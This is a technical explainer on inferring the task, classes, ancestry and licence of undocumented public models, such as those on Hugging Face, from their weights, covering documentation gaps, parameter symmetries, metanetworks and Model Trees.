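# Documenting undocumented public machine learning models from their weights

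## What public models leave undocumented, and what their weights can supply

Documenting a machine learning model from its weights means examining the numbers that training produced to work out what the model does and where it came from. This is necessary because anybody can upload a trained model to a public repository and leave its description blank. Hugging Face, which runs the largest such repository, listed 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the company's mid-year report. In surveys since 2022, more than half of the models covered had no usable description.

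A user might download an image classifier and get a weights file of about 340 megabytes and a configuration file of a few lines. The configuration file gives the architecture as ViT-Base, a common image-recognition network with about 86 million weights, and the number of outputs as 50. The model card, which should describe the model, is empty. The user can load the model, run a photograph through it and get 50 scores, the highest in position 31, but the download doesn't include a list of what the positions stand for. It also lacks the training images, any test results and any record of the earlier model the uploader started from.

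### Terms

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the fixed plan of multiplications and additions that uses those numbers. Together, the weights and architecture determine what a model computes for any input. A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights.

A model card is a document published with a model to describe its purpose, training data, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 while at Google (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). On Hugging Face, the card is a text file with a header of machine-readable tags for details such as the task, licence and training dataset. The uploader can write anything below the header or leave that space blank.

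Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It costs far less than training from scratch, and much of the repository consists of models adapted from others. In its spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family of language models alone.

Many uploaders publish only the change that fine-tuning made, in a compact form called a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). For a weight matrix W of the base model, the adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

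W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 × 16 and A at 16 × 4,096, the adapter needs 131,072 numbers for that layer, less than 1% as many. An adapter does nothing without its base model, so if the uploader doesn't name the base, users must identify it before they can use the adapter. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that developers of image generators mostly publish adapters, whereas developers of image classifiers almost always fine-tune and publish the whole network.

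Weight-space learning is machine learning that takes the weights of trained models as its input data. A metanetwork is a model that predicts a property of another model from that model's weights, or from its responses to probes (input vectors, often learned, used to draw out a description). *What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) defines the task formally for a collection of N models. The i-th model has weights W⁽ⁱ⁾ and a label vector y⁽ⁱ⁾ of C zeros and ones, with one entry for each attribute it might have, such as "its training data included peacocks". The metanetwork learns from the pairs (W⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾) to predict y from W, and the user then gives it the weights of a model whose y nobody recorded. Somebody must first find well-documented models, or train models with known properties, before the metanetwork can help with the rest.

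### How much documentation is missing

The most precise figure comes from Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. They collected the cards of all 55,280 models on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022 and discarded the empty ones, which left 21,902. They describe the remaining 60.38% as models without a card, but their procedure also counts models with blank cards, which leave users equally without documentation.

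Three months later, in *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 repositories and found a card file in 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, although the paper prints 44.2%. About 57% therefore had no card, which is roughly consistent with the earlier result given the different date and test. Horwitz and colleagues, writing in 2025 when the repository held over 1.5 million models, put the share without a card at over 60% in two places and over 50% in a third. Taken literally, the two figures are compatible, and for the higher one they cite earlier papers from their own group. It is safe to conclude that more than half of the models had no card. The repository has roughly doubled in size since then, and the share may have changed.

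Heo and colleagues give a much lower figure, writing that documentation is incomplete or missing for approximately 23% of models on Hugging Face. They cite Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*. In that paper, the 23% refers to models without a task tag, which were 36,109 of the 159,132 whose metadata Pepe and colleagues gathered in February 2023. A model can have a task tag but no description, so this figure does not estimate missing documentation. More relevantly, the same study found that only 14% of the models had a tag naming a training dataset, and 32% specified a licence.

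Nearly all popular models have cards. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found some form of card for 498 of them, or 99.6%. Liang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2022, when the minority of repositories with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads. Both results are consistent with most models lacking cards, because downloads are so concentrated. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads and that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In March, Hugging Face had put the share below 200 downloads at about half. Growth cannot explain the difference, since the share would have risen only to about two-thirds even if every model added in between had gone unused. The company may have counted differently. On either figure, users will nearly always find a card for a well-known model but will often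 find none for an unusual one.

The share of models with a documented licence depends heavily on which models are counted. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85.0% of their top 500. Pepe and colleagues found one for 32% of all models in 2023, and Horwitz and colleagues report licence details for only 8% of all models in 2025. The gap between the last two figures is harder to explain. The share may have fallen because many models uploaded after 2023 had no documentation, or the two groups may have counted different fields.

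Even when a model has a card, the card can be nearly useless. In a random sample of 378 non-empty cards, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found a training-data section in 57.7%, but in 30.2% of the cards, about half of those with the section, it was only a heading. Sections on metrics appeared in 6.9% of the sample, and sections on ethical considerations in 0.3%. Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 of their cards for section keywords and found sections on training in 74.3%, limitations in 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%. Horwitz and colleagues report that, across the whole repository, accuracy is documented for fewer than 15% of models and the parent model for fewer than 30%.

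Popular models are better documented in some respects but not in others. Pepe and colleagues read the cards of 389 models, chosen as the most-downloaded within each type of task, and found that 58% identified the training data in some way, while only 18% described a possible bias. None of the cards for the 62 reinforcement-learning models named a dataset, perhaps because such models learn from a simulated environment. Within the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no relation between the number of downloads and how much useful information a card gave on safety and governance; the developer's habits mattered more. They also note that developers often train a model on text or judgements from another model but rarely disclose this in any standard way, even in long cards.

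### Why better cards will not close the gap

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and found that time pressure and technical complexity were among the causes of incomplete cards. Writing cards afterwards is also slow. For an experiment on whether cards raise downloads, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, and Liang and colleagues report an average of 40 minutes for each. At that rate, if 60% of today's 2.96 million models lack a card, writing the missing cards would take one person about 590 years of full-time work. Those 42 models were also among the 5,000 most downloaded, so the writer had some chance of finding information about them elsewhere, but there may be none to find for an obscure model.

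A repository could instead require documentation at upload. Horwitz and colleagues expect this to fail because few programmers comment their code, even though everyone recommends it. The analogy is only suggestive, since a repository can reject an undocumented upload, while a programming language cannot reject an uncommented program. Their stronger argument is that a new rule would do nothing for the millions of models already uploaded. Software that drafts or summarises model cards from existing text cannot help where there is no text to work from.

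They call undocumented models "lost models" and propose a remedy, a graph of all public models called a Model Atlas. Each node is a model with its known attributes, and each directed edge is a change of weights that turned one model into another, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). The atlas they drew from the documented part of Hugging Face has about 63,000 of the 1.5 million models then online. Filling in the rest means inferring attributes and edges from the models themselves. In their example, tens of thousands of models were trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with "peacock" as one of its classes, yet a search of Hugging Face for "peacock" returned fewer than 100 results, so someone who needs a peacock recogniser will probably train another one.

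### What a user needs to know

Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 95 developers who reuse language models from Hugging Face, and asked what information matters when they choose one. Model size was critical for 40.3%, documentation for 37.5%, the licence for 34.7%, benchmark results for 26.4%, disclosure of the base model for 25.0% and a task label for 19.4%. Only about one in twenty of the developers invited took part, so the percentages are rough, but the list is still a reasonable guide to what a description should contain. Model size is the only item that anyone can read directly from the file.

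For a model with no card, the list needs some additions. Users of a classifier must know its classes, and users of an image generator must know which subjects or styles it learned. The list should also include hidden behaviour, since a model may act normally on almost every input but differently when a certain phrase or pattern appears, whether or not its trainer intended this. The table shows what the weights could contribute under each heading.

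| What the user wants to know | What the weights could in principle supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The form of the inputs and outputs, and the computation between them | A name for the task |
| Classes or concepts | The patterns to which each output responds | Words for those patterns |
| Training data | Traces of the kind of data used | The exact files, their source and the permission to use them |
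| Ancestor | Closeness to the weights of a candidate ancestor | The candidates |
| Performance | The model's answer to every test item | A test set with correct answers, or other models with known scores |
| Hidden behaviour | The behaviour itself, since it is part of what the model computes | Some idea of where to look |
| Licence and intended use | Nothing | The uploader |

A model's weights and architecture determine its output for every input, so they also determine which pictures raise the score in position 31 and whether some odd phrase changes a language model's answers. That information is in the file, though it may be hard to extract. The weights don't contain class names such as "peacock", because a network that separates peacocks from hens would be the same network if its trainer had numbered the classes or named them in Finnish. Every method that turns weights into a description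 in words therefore has to get the words from another source, usually other models whose classes somebody recorded.

A model's performance depends on the test as well as the model. The same classifier can score well on studio photographs and badly on blurred ones, and its weights determine both scores equally. Any claim about accuracy based on the weights is therefore always about a particular test, which the user often has to infer.

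A model's weights hold only the effects of its training data and ancestry. Ancestry tends to be easier to detect, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. It is also useful to know because, as Horwitz and colleagues point out, a model inherits the training data of its ancestors, and a known bias in an ancestor gives reason to look for the same bias in its descendants. Training data is harder to identify from the weights. A metanetwork may detect that a classifier learned from pictures of dogs, but two different sets of dog pictures could leave nearly the same weights. The method therefore can't be expected to recover a list of training files, let alone evidence that the people in the pictures consented.

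A model's licence and intended use depend on what a person permits and intends, and neither affects the model's arithmetic. A missing licence can still be guessed from the model's relatives. Horwitz and colleagues grouped models that had the same parent and no descendants of their own, then filled in missing licences by majority vote within each group. The guess was right for 85% of models, compared with 49% when they always guessed the most common licence overall. The result is what the uploader probably declared or would have declared. It doesn't give the user permission, and a description of the model should mark it as a guess.

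### Reading the weights and running the model

People use "from parameters alone" in two senses. In the strict sense, a program computes a prediction about the model from some or all of its parameters, without running it. In the looser sense, users run the model on inputs they choose, but without the original training data or documentation. Running the model gives direct evidence of its behaviour but requires suitable inputs and a working copy of the model, neither of which the strict approach needs.

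One family of methods seems to fall in between. Heo and colleagues take the weight matrix X of a single layer, with n inputs and m outputs, and multiply it by a matrix U whose r columns are learned probe vectors. The product XU shows how that layer responds to each probe. No picture or sentence passes through the network and the other layers play no part, so this counts as reading in the strict sense, even though the word "probe" suggests an experiment on a running model. When Horwitz and colleagues write of probing, on the other hand, they mean that the whole model f processes a set of inputs x₁, …, xₘ, and that its answers in a row serve as its description:

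φ(f) = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₘ))

Running a single model is often the best way to learn what it does when its inputs and outputs are known, but it can reveal little when the model card is empty. The user of the fifty-output classifier can collect scores for a thousand photographs and see that the score at position 31 rises for birds with long tails. To label that class "peacock" rather than "pheasant", the user needs photographs of both, and so must already have thought of the right answer. If the model learned to grade cell samples or sort satellite images, one class will still score highest for each holiday photograph, but the scores will be meaningless.

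Choosing inputs is even harder for generative models. An image-generation adapter may respond strongly only to a made-up word that its trainer used for the subject. A fine-tuned language model may differ from its base model only on one topic in one language. Thousands of ordinary prompts can miss the change, and the user can't tell from the outputs that it exists.

Compute becomes a concern when the question covers more than a few models. The description φ(f) takes m passes through each model, so running a thousand inputs through each of 2.96 million models takes about three billion passes, plus the work of loading each model with the correct software. Horwitz and colleagues name running time as the main limitation of such methods, although simple sets of inputs have done better than many more elaborate techniques for reading weights. Reading weights can take much less compute. A typical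 matrix in ViT-Base has 768 rows and 768 columns, about 590,000 numbers or 0.7% of the network, and a program can fetch that matrix alone.

However, it cannot simply compare the matrix with those of other models, because two classifiers with the same architecture and the same output for every picture can have quite different numbers in the same place in their files.

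## Why models that behave alike can have very different weights

The weights of two models trained for the same task usually differ far more than the task requires. Researchers use the term nuisance variation for differences in weights that don't bear on the property they want to predict, so what counts as nuisance depends on that property. For example, differences caused by the learning rate are a nuisance to a user who wants to know a classifier's classes, but useful to someone who wants to know how the uploader trained it. Some nuisance variation exists because a network can compute the same function with its neurons in a different order or with scale divided differently between its layers. The rest comes from training, which usually starts from random weights and depends on settings the trainer chose.

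### Neuron order

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function, the activation function, to the sum. A popular choice is relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to write out in full:

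f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 5·relu(3x)

One neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the other has 3 and 5. An input of 1 gives an output of 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17. A file that lists the incoming weights and then the outgoing ones would contain (1, 3, 2, 5).

Swapping the neurons, along with their connections, changes the file to (3, 1, 5, 2). The output for 1 is still 17, and all other outputs stay the same too, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But as points, the two lists are √(2² + 2² + 3² + 3²) = √26 ≈ 5.1 apart, nearly as far as each is from zero (6.2). Averaging them position by position gives (2, 2, 3.5, 3.5), a network whose output for 1 is 3.5 × 2 + 3.5 × 2 = 14 instead of 17. A program that averages equivalent models this way can therefore produce a model that behaves differently from both.

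This property, permutation symmetry, holds in networks of any size. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write it in matrix form. Suppose a layer has weights W and biases b (constants that the neurons add to their sums), and the next layer has weights V. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders the neurons:

W′ = PW,  b′ = Pb,  V′ = VPᵀ

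Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the next layer undoes the reordering and the function stays the same. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), this works for any activation function, as long as every neuron in the layer uses the same one.

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so the layer in the example above has 2, and a layer of 512 neurons has 512!, or about 10^1166. Ainsworth and colleagues count 10^3498 orderings for a network with three such layers and 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Only the random seed, the number from which the training program generates its random choices, determines which of the equivalent versions a training run reaches.

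### Scale

The two-neuron network has another kind of freedom. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives (10, 3, 0.2, 5), and the output for 1 is 0.2 × 10 + 5 × 3 = 17 again. This works because relu(10x) equals 10·relu(x). The general rule, as given in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), covers a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a:

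(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), for any α > 0

Each ReLU neuron can have its own scaling factor α, so a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent versions even when its neurons stay in order. The scaling rule fails for activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, whose output levels off as the input grows.

Training is not equally likely to produce all of these versions. Many trainers use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 39 for (1, 3, 2, 5) and about 134 for (10, 3, 0.2, 5), so weight decay makes such lopsided versions less likely. It does not favour any order of the neurons, because the sum is the same in every order.

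*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries in other parts of a network. If all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights change sign, the network's output stays the same. Batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's sums to a standard range, cancels any positive factor in the incoming weights, so the outgoing weights need not change. Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, cancels any amount that is the same for every score. In the fifty-output classifier, adding the same list of numbers to each of the fifty rows of the last weight matrix therefore changes none of the probabilities.

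Transformers, the family of architectures that includes ViT-Base and most language models, have attention layers whose weights can change in even more ways without affecting the model's behavior. These layers use one weight matrix to compute "queries" and another to compute "keys", then compare queries with keys by multiplying them together. Only the product of the two matrices affects the result, so one can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is multiplied by its inverse. The same is true of the thin matrices B and A of a LoRA adapter.

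### Random starting weights

Networks trained from different seeds appear to differ in more than the order of their neurons. If order were the only difference, reordering one network to match the other would make the files nearly identical. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) trained pairs of networks from different seeds and searched for the reordering that brought one as close as possible to the other. Reordering reduced the distance between their weights by about 7% for two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet20, and by 18% and 20% for two simpler networks. Finding the best ordering across all layers is computationally intractable, so the search may have missed better ones.

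Yet the reordered networks were close in the ways that matter for their output. The average of two aligned ResNet20 models classified 88.8% of test pictures correctly, whereas averaging without alignment spoiled the function in the two-neuron example. To explain this, Ito and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the layer amplifies it. Reordering neurons can change the directions but not the singular values. In the hidden layers of ten networks that differed only in their seeds, the singular values were almost the same, and the best reorderings mainly lined up the directions with the largest ones. Much of the remaining distance therefore probably lies in directions that barely affect the output. This variation is harder to remove than differences in neuron order, because no exact rule separates it from the variation that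 matters for the output.

### Training settings

Learning rate, training time and similar settings also change the weights. In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so a rate of 0.0005 moves the weights about 17 times as far as a rate of 0.00003 for the same gradient. Two people could fine-tune the same model on the same pictures and get classifiers with similar accuracy whose weights are quite different distances from the original model's.

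These effects can be regular enough for a program to detect. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) trained 1,000 tiny networks, each with 100 weights and differing only in their seed, for 75 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They then trained a metanetwork to compress the weights into a short summary. In their main set-up, a linear formula applied to the summary accounted for 97% of the variation in how many epochs a network had trained. These networks are far smaller than ViT-Base, but the result shows that training time can strongly affect weights. A metanetwork trained to detect classes must learn to ignore that effect.

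In *Representing Model Weights with Language using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) varied the training settings to make their tests realistic. They built Model Jungle, a collection of 14,000 fine-tuned vision and image-generation models with known training classes. For each image classifier, they drew the learning rate at random from seven values between 0.00003 and 0.0005 and the number of epochs from 2 to 9. They also varied the weight decay, how the learning rate changed during training, and whether the training program randomly cropped or flipped the pictures.

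### Shared starts against random starts

Horwitz and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on how much the starting weights matter when identifying which classes a model learned. They randomly set aside 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR100, a collection of small images. They then chose 25 of the remaining classes and trained a ResNet9, a small image classifier, on those 25 for one epoch.

They then trained two groups of 500 ResNet9 models. Each model learned to recognise 25 classes drawn at random from the 50 set aside. The groups differed only in that every model in one started from the briefly trained ResNet9, while each model in the other started from its own random weights.

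For each group, a separate metanetwork learned to predict which of the 50 classes a model had trained on. Every model had trained on half of them, so guessing would be right about 0.5 of the time. The metanetwork was a single linear layer that took one weight matrix X and scored class k with a weighted sum of the entries:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼ

Here C holds one learned coefficient for each position in the matrix and each class. In the 2025 version of the paper, accuracy was 0.502 on models with random starts, no better than guessing, and 0.844 on models with a shared start. In the first version, from 2024, accuracy was also 0.502 for random starts but 0.940 for a shared start.

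The formula gives each position the same coefficient in every model, so it can work only if that position plays a similar part in all of them. When models start from different random weights, a neuron that responds to fur might be number 12 in one model and number 300 in the next, or have no close counterpart. The information may still be in those weights despite the score of 0.502, and a more flexible metanetwork, or one that saw all the layers, might have found some of it.

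The experiment used one small architecture and one image dataset. Its shared ancestor had trained for only one epoch, whereas the public models that people fine-tune have usually trained for much longer. The benefit could be larger in practice, since a well-trained ancestor may need to change less. The two groups differed both in whether the models shared a start and in whether they had any earlier training, so the comparison can't show whether 500 models that began from the same untrained random weights would have been just as easy to read.

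### Negative transfer between families

A Model Tree is the set of all models fine-tuned, directly or through intermediate models, from one common ancestor, called the root. Horwitz and colleagues found that a metanetwork trained on several trees was less accurate than one trained on a single tree, although more training data usually improves a machine learning model. This effect is called negative transfer. With 350 training models from one tree, accuracy on that tree was 0.844. Adding models from other trees lowered it to 0.752 with 700 models in total, 0.686 with 1,050 and 0.724 with 1,400. Accuracy partly recovered with 1,400 models, so the results don't show that each additional tree does more harm.

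Negative transfer also appears in larger networks, though in a milder form. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling four trees of image classifiers from Model Jungle, one of ResNet models and three of ViT-Base models with different roots. In the first, each tree had a separate metanetwork. In the second, the trees shared most of the metanetwork, and each had only its own probes and a small conversion step. Sharing lowered the average accuracy from 85.78% to 82.94%. Most of the loss came from one tree, whose accuracy dropped from 81.26% to 74.41%.

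Shin and colleagues attribute the loss to the roots, since each model's weights still contain the weights of its tree's root, and the root's weights differ from tree to tree. When they subtracted a learned reference for each tree before reading the weights, the loss from sharing fell to 1.44 points. Removing most of what the models in a tree had in common thus eliminated about half the loss, which supports their explanation. The remaining loss must have another cause, or the subtraction was incomplete.

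### Why a shared start helps

The weights of a fine-tuned model are the weights of its root plus whatever fine-tuning changed:

W = W_root + Δ

Subtracting one model from another in the same tree cancels the root's weights and leaves Δ₁ − Δ₂. Suppose two people fine-tune the two-neuron network, producing (1.1, 3, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 2, 5.2). The difference is (0.1, 0, 0, −0.2), which shows what each of them changed. If the second file listed its neurons in the opposite order, as (3, 1, 5.2, 2), the difference would be (−1.9, 2, −3.2, 3). The differences caused by the order would hide the much smaller changes from fine-tuning.

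The cancellation is useful only if fine-tuning leaves neurons in corresponding positions, and there are good reasons to expect that it usually does. Training changes weights in small steps and has no operation that swaps two neurons. A straight path from (1, 3, 2, 5) to (3, 1, 5, 2) passes through their average, where the output for an input of 1 is 14 instead of 17. Training that rewards correct outputs would tend to avoid that path, and completing the swap would not improve the outputs because they would be the same as before.

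Shin and colleagues measured how far each ViT-Base model in Model Jungle lay from the average weights of its own tree and from the averages of the other trees. The closest model from outside a tree was 1.7 to 3.6 times as far from that tree's average as the tree's most distant member. The models had therefore stayed close to their starting weights, which is indirect evidence that their neurons kept their places. A direct test would have to match the neurons one by one. Long fine-tuning at a high learning rate could move a model much further, and Shin and colleagues leave open how their analysis holds up under long training schedules.

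### How methods deal with nuisance variation

One response is to use features that stay the same when neurons are reordered, such as the mean, variance and quantiles of a layer's weights. Schürholt and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that such statistics predict a model's test accuracy better than the raw weights do. However, the statistics don't record which neuron connects to which, and they seem to contain little information about a model's training classes. When Horwitz and colleagues used them to predict the training classes of models in Model Jungle, the accuracy was 0.631 for the ResNet tree and between 0.502 and 0.522 for the three ViT-Base trees. The statistics also still depend on scale. In the two-neuron network, multiplying one incoming weight by 10 raises the average incoming weight from 2 to 6.5.

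The exact symmetries do not change the outputs of the whole model. However, when a single layer is multiplied by probe vectors, the order of the resulting values still depends on the order of its neurons. In the example, a probe of 1 produces (1, 3) at the hidden layer before the swap and (3, 1) after it.

Another option is to build the symmetry into the metanetwork, so that it must give the same prediction for every reordered copy of a model. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such designs, including some that treat the network as a graph of connected neurons. A simpler approach is to train an ordinary metanetwork on randomly reordered copies so that it learns to ignore their order. When Schürholt and colleagues tried this with a metanetwork that compressed and then reconstructed weights, the share of the variation it could reconstruct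 rose from 49% to 73% in one set-up. Either approach removes only the symmetries that its designer knows about. Ito and colleagues found that two networks from different random starts still differ after the best reordering, so the metanetwork needs another way to handle that difference.

The remaining option is to avoid the problem by comparing only models that started from the same weights. Researchers who fit a separate small network to each scene or signal deliberately start them all from the same weights, and *inr2action* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes this as the standard way to keep the fitted weights comparable. Somebody documenting public models can't choose their starting weights, but many of those models share a starting point. Among roughly 250,000 models on Hugging Face whose cards named a base model, Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 20 trees, each made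 up of models descended from a common base, contained half of the models, and that the 196 trees with at least 100 members contained over 70%.

Those figures leave out every model whose uploader didn't name a base, including models with empty cards. Such a model may well belong to one of the large trees, since so many documented models do, but its user must first work out which one.

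## Identifying a model's architecture and ancestor

Without running an undocumented model, a user can learn most of its architecture from the list of arrays in its file, and can often find its ancestor by comparing its weights with those of known models.

### Reading the file

A checkpoint consists mainly of tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as weight matrices and bias vectors. Each tensor has a name, a shape and a number format. A safetensors file lists all three in a header at the start, so a program can read them without downloading the rest of the file. Older PyTorch checkpoints often use pickle, a Python format, and loading a pickle file can run any code its uploader put there. The safe way to inspect one is with a tool that lists its contents without executing them.

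The configuration file is plain text and safe to read. Besides the architecture, it sometimes contains class names or the name of the checkpoint that the trainer loaded. An uploader can edit this file or copy it from another model, so users should check it against the weights.

Suppose the last matrix of an image classifier has the shape 1000 × 1280. The model computes 1,280 features from each picture and combines them into 1,000 outputs. The 1,000 outputs suggest ImageNet, whose most widely used version has 1,000 classes, but any other set of 1,000 categories would give the same shape. The 1,280 features don't identify the architecture either, because networks as different as MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-Huge all end with that many.

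The full list of shapes is more informative. For the fifty-output classifier, it would include these:

| Tensor | Shape | What the shape shows |
|---|---|---|
| First projection | 768 × 3 × 16 × 16 | The model takes pictures with three colour channels, cuts them into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and computes 768 features for each |
| Position vectors | 197 × 768 | There are 196 squares and one extra position, so a square picture measures 14 × 16 = 224 pixels on each side |
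| Query matrix, in each of 12 blocks | 768 × 768 | The network has 12 attention layers, each 768 features wide |
| Final matrix | 50 × 768 | The model has 50 outputs |

The shapes leave out some settings that affect the output. An attention layer divides its 768 features into groups called heads, and 12 heads of 64 features use matrices of the same shapes as 8 heads of 96. The activation function and the scaling of pixel values don't affect the shapes either. Users must take these settings from the configuration files or from the standard version of the architecture.

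For a LoRA adapter, the tensor names usually show which layers it changes, and a pair of matrices measuring 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096 shows that the base layer is 4,096 features wide. Several base models may still fit these shapes. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, for example, have identically shaped attention and feed-forward layers, so an adapter made for one will load on the other without an error.

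### What a Model Tree records

The same problem arises with whole networks. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) point out in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (first posted as *On the Origin of Llamas*) that three unrelated models, DINO, MAE and CLIP, all use the ViT-Base architecture. Their developers trained them separately and by different methods, so a new classifier with ViT-Base weight shapes could descend from any of them or from some other model.

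In a Model Tree, an arrow runs from each parent to every model fine-tuned directly from it, and every model except the root has exactly one parent.

A user can therefore ask which tree a model belongs to separately from which model in that tree is its parent. The first question is much easier, and answering it is enough to choose a metanetwork trained on that tree.

### Assigning a model to a tree

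A fine-tuned model tends to remain close to its root. To measure how far apart two models u and v are, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen take the Euclidean distance between each pair of corresponding weight matrices and average over the L layers:

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

The comparison skips the final layer if the trainer replaced it, which often happens when the number of classes changes. In a test tree of 21 models, the measured distance between two models had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of arrows between them.

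With a short list of candidate roots, a user can simply measure the distance to each. Without one, the user can group a large collection of models by distance and see which group the new model joins. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, the retitled paper behind Model Jungle, use hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest models or groups. They read the number of trees from the resulting diagram and average the weights in each group k to get a centre X̂ₖ. A new model with weight matrix X goes to the nearest centre:

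R(X) = arg minₖ ‖X − X̂ₖ‖

This calculation needs only one layer. Collections of up to 10,000 models were clustered in under five minutes, and every model was assigned to the correct tree.

Shin and colleagues ran a stricter test on the three ViT-Base trees in Model Jungle, which shapes cannot tell apart. They pooled all 2,988 fine-tuned models without their labels and grouped them with k-means, which alternates between assigning each model to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the average of its members. With k = 3, the groups matched the true trees exactly for each of three layers and five random seeds. They then built the groups from the training models alone and assigned the other 895 models to the nearest centre, again without error.

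This follows from the distances between the models and the tree means. In the MAE tree, one of the hardest cases, every model was within 21.2 of its own tree's mean and at least 36.0 from any other tree's mean. The ratio of the second distance to the first was 1.7 there and up to 3.6 elsewhere.

This result applies to trees whose roots different teams trained separately, and k-means was given the correct number of trees. Public repositories contain models from trees missing from the collection. The nearest-centre rule still assigns these models to a tree, because some centre is always nearest. A sensible precaution is to compare a new model's distance from the centre with the distances of the tree's known members. If the farthest known member is 21.2 from the MAE centre, a ViT-Base model at a distance of 35 probably belongs to another tree or has had unusually long fine-tuning.

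A standalone LoRA adapter file contains only the change BA, without the root's weights, so its distance to a root can't be used to identify its origin. The user has to rely instead on the configuration file, the matrix shapes and tests with each plausible base model.

### The cost of wrong membership

Shin and colleagues also measured the effect of putting some models in the wrong group. For each ViT-Base tree, they replaced a fraction of the models used to train its metanetwork with models from the other trees. They chose the models closest to the tree's mean because these would be the easiest to mistake for members of the tree. The metanetwork then predicted the training classes of models that did belong to the tree.

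Accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when 5% of the training models were replaced, and by 3.6 to 5.3 points when 10% were. The MAE tree had the largest drop, from 85.4% to 82.8% and then 80.1%. A few errors in the collection therefore have a noticeable but limited effect on accuracy.

The experiment didn't test what happens when a user assigns the undocumented model itself to the wrong ancestor. If a user sends a DINO descendant to the metanetwork for MAE, the metanetwork will treat each weight as though it had started from MAE's value. Its predictions could be worthless, and the user couldn't tell from their format.

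### How many models belong to known trees

Horwitz and colleagues found that trees with at least 100 members hold over 70% of models. They used a list from late September 2024, when Hugging Face had about 800,000 models, and could count only the 250,000 or so whose cards named a base model.

The 70% amounts to roughly 175,000 models, or 22% of the repository. That would be the true coverage if none of the 550,000 models without a declared base belonged to a large tree. If all of them did, coverage would be about 90%. The actual figure is probably well inside that range, since people who leave cards blank still have good reason to fine-tune popular models. But uploaders who declare a base may differ from those who don't, so narrowing the range would require assigning a random sample of the undeclared models to trees.

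Even a model in a large tree may have an ancestor that is no longer available. Of the 33,870 models that Horwitz and colleagues identified in the Model Atlas paper as sources for other models, 1,612 had disappeared from the repository. Removing one page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, broke 3,038 references. The remaining descendants can partly replace a missing root. In the layers that Shin and colleagues read, the average of a tree's fine-tuned models differed from the root by only 1.6% to 4.0% of the size of the root's weights.

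### Finding the parent

For vision models, identifying the root usually identifies the parent too. Horwitz and colleagues examined over 314,000 models for the atlas and found that more than 96% of the vision models were one step from a root. Only 55% of the language models were that close, and over 5% were at least five steps away.

When there are intermediate models, distance can show that two models are related but not which came first, because the distance from u to v equals the distance from v to u. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen proposed using kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For the weights w of one layer with mean μ, it is

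k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

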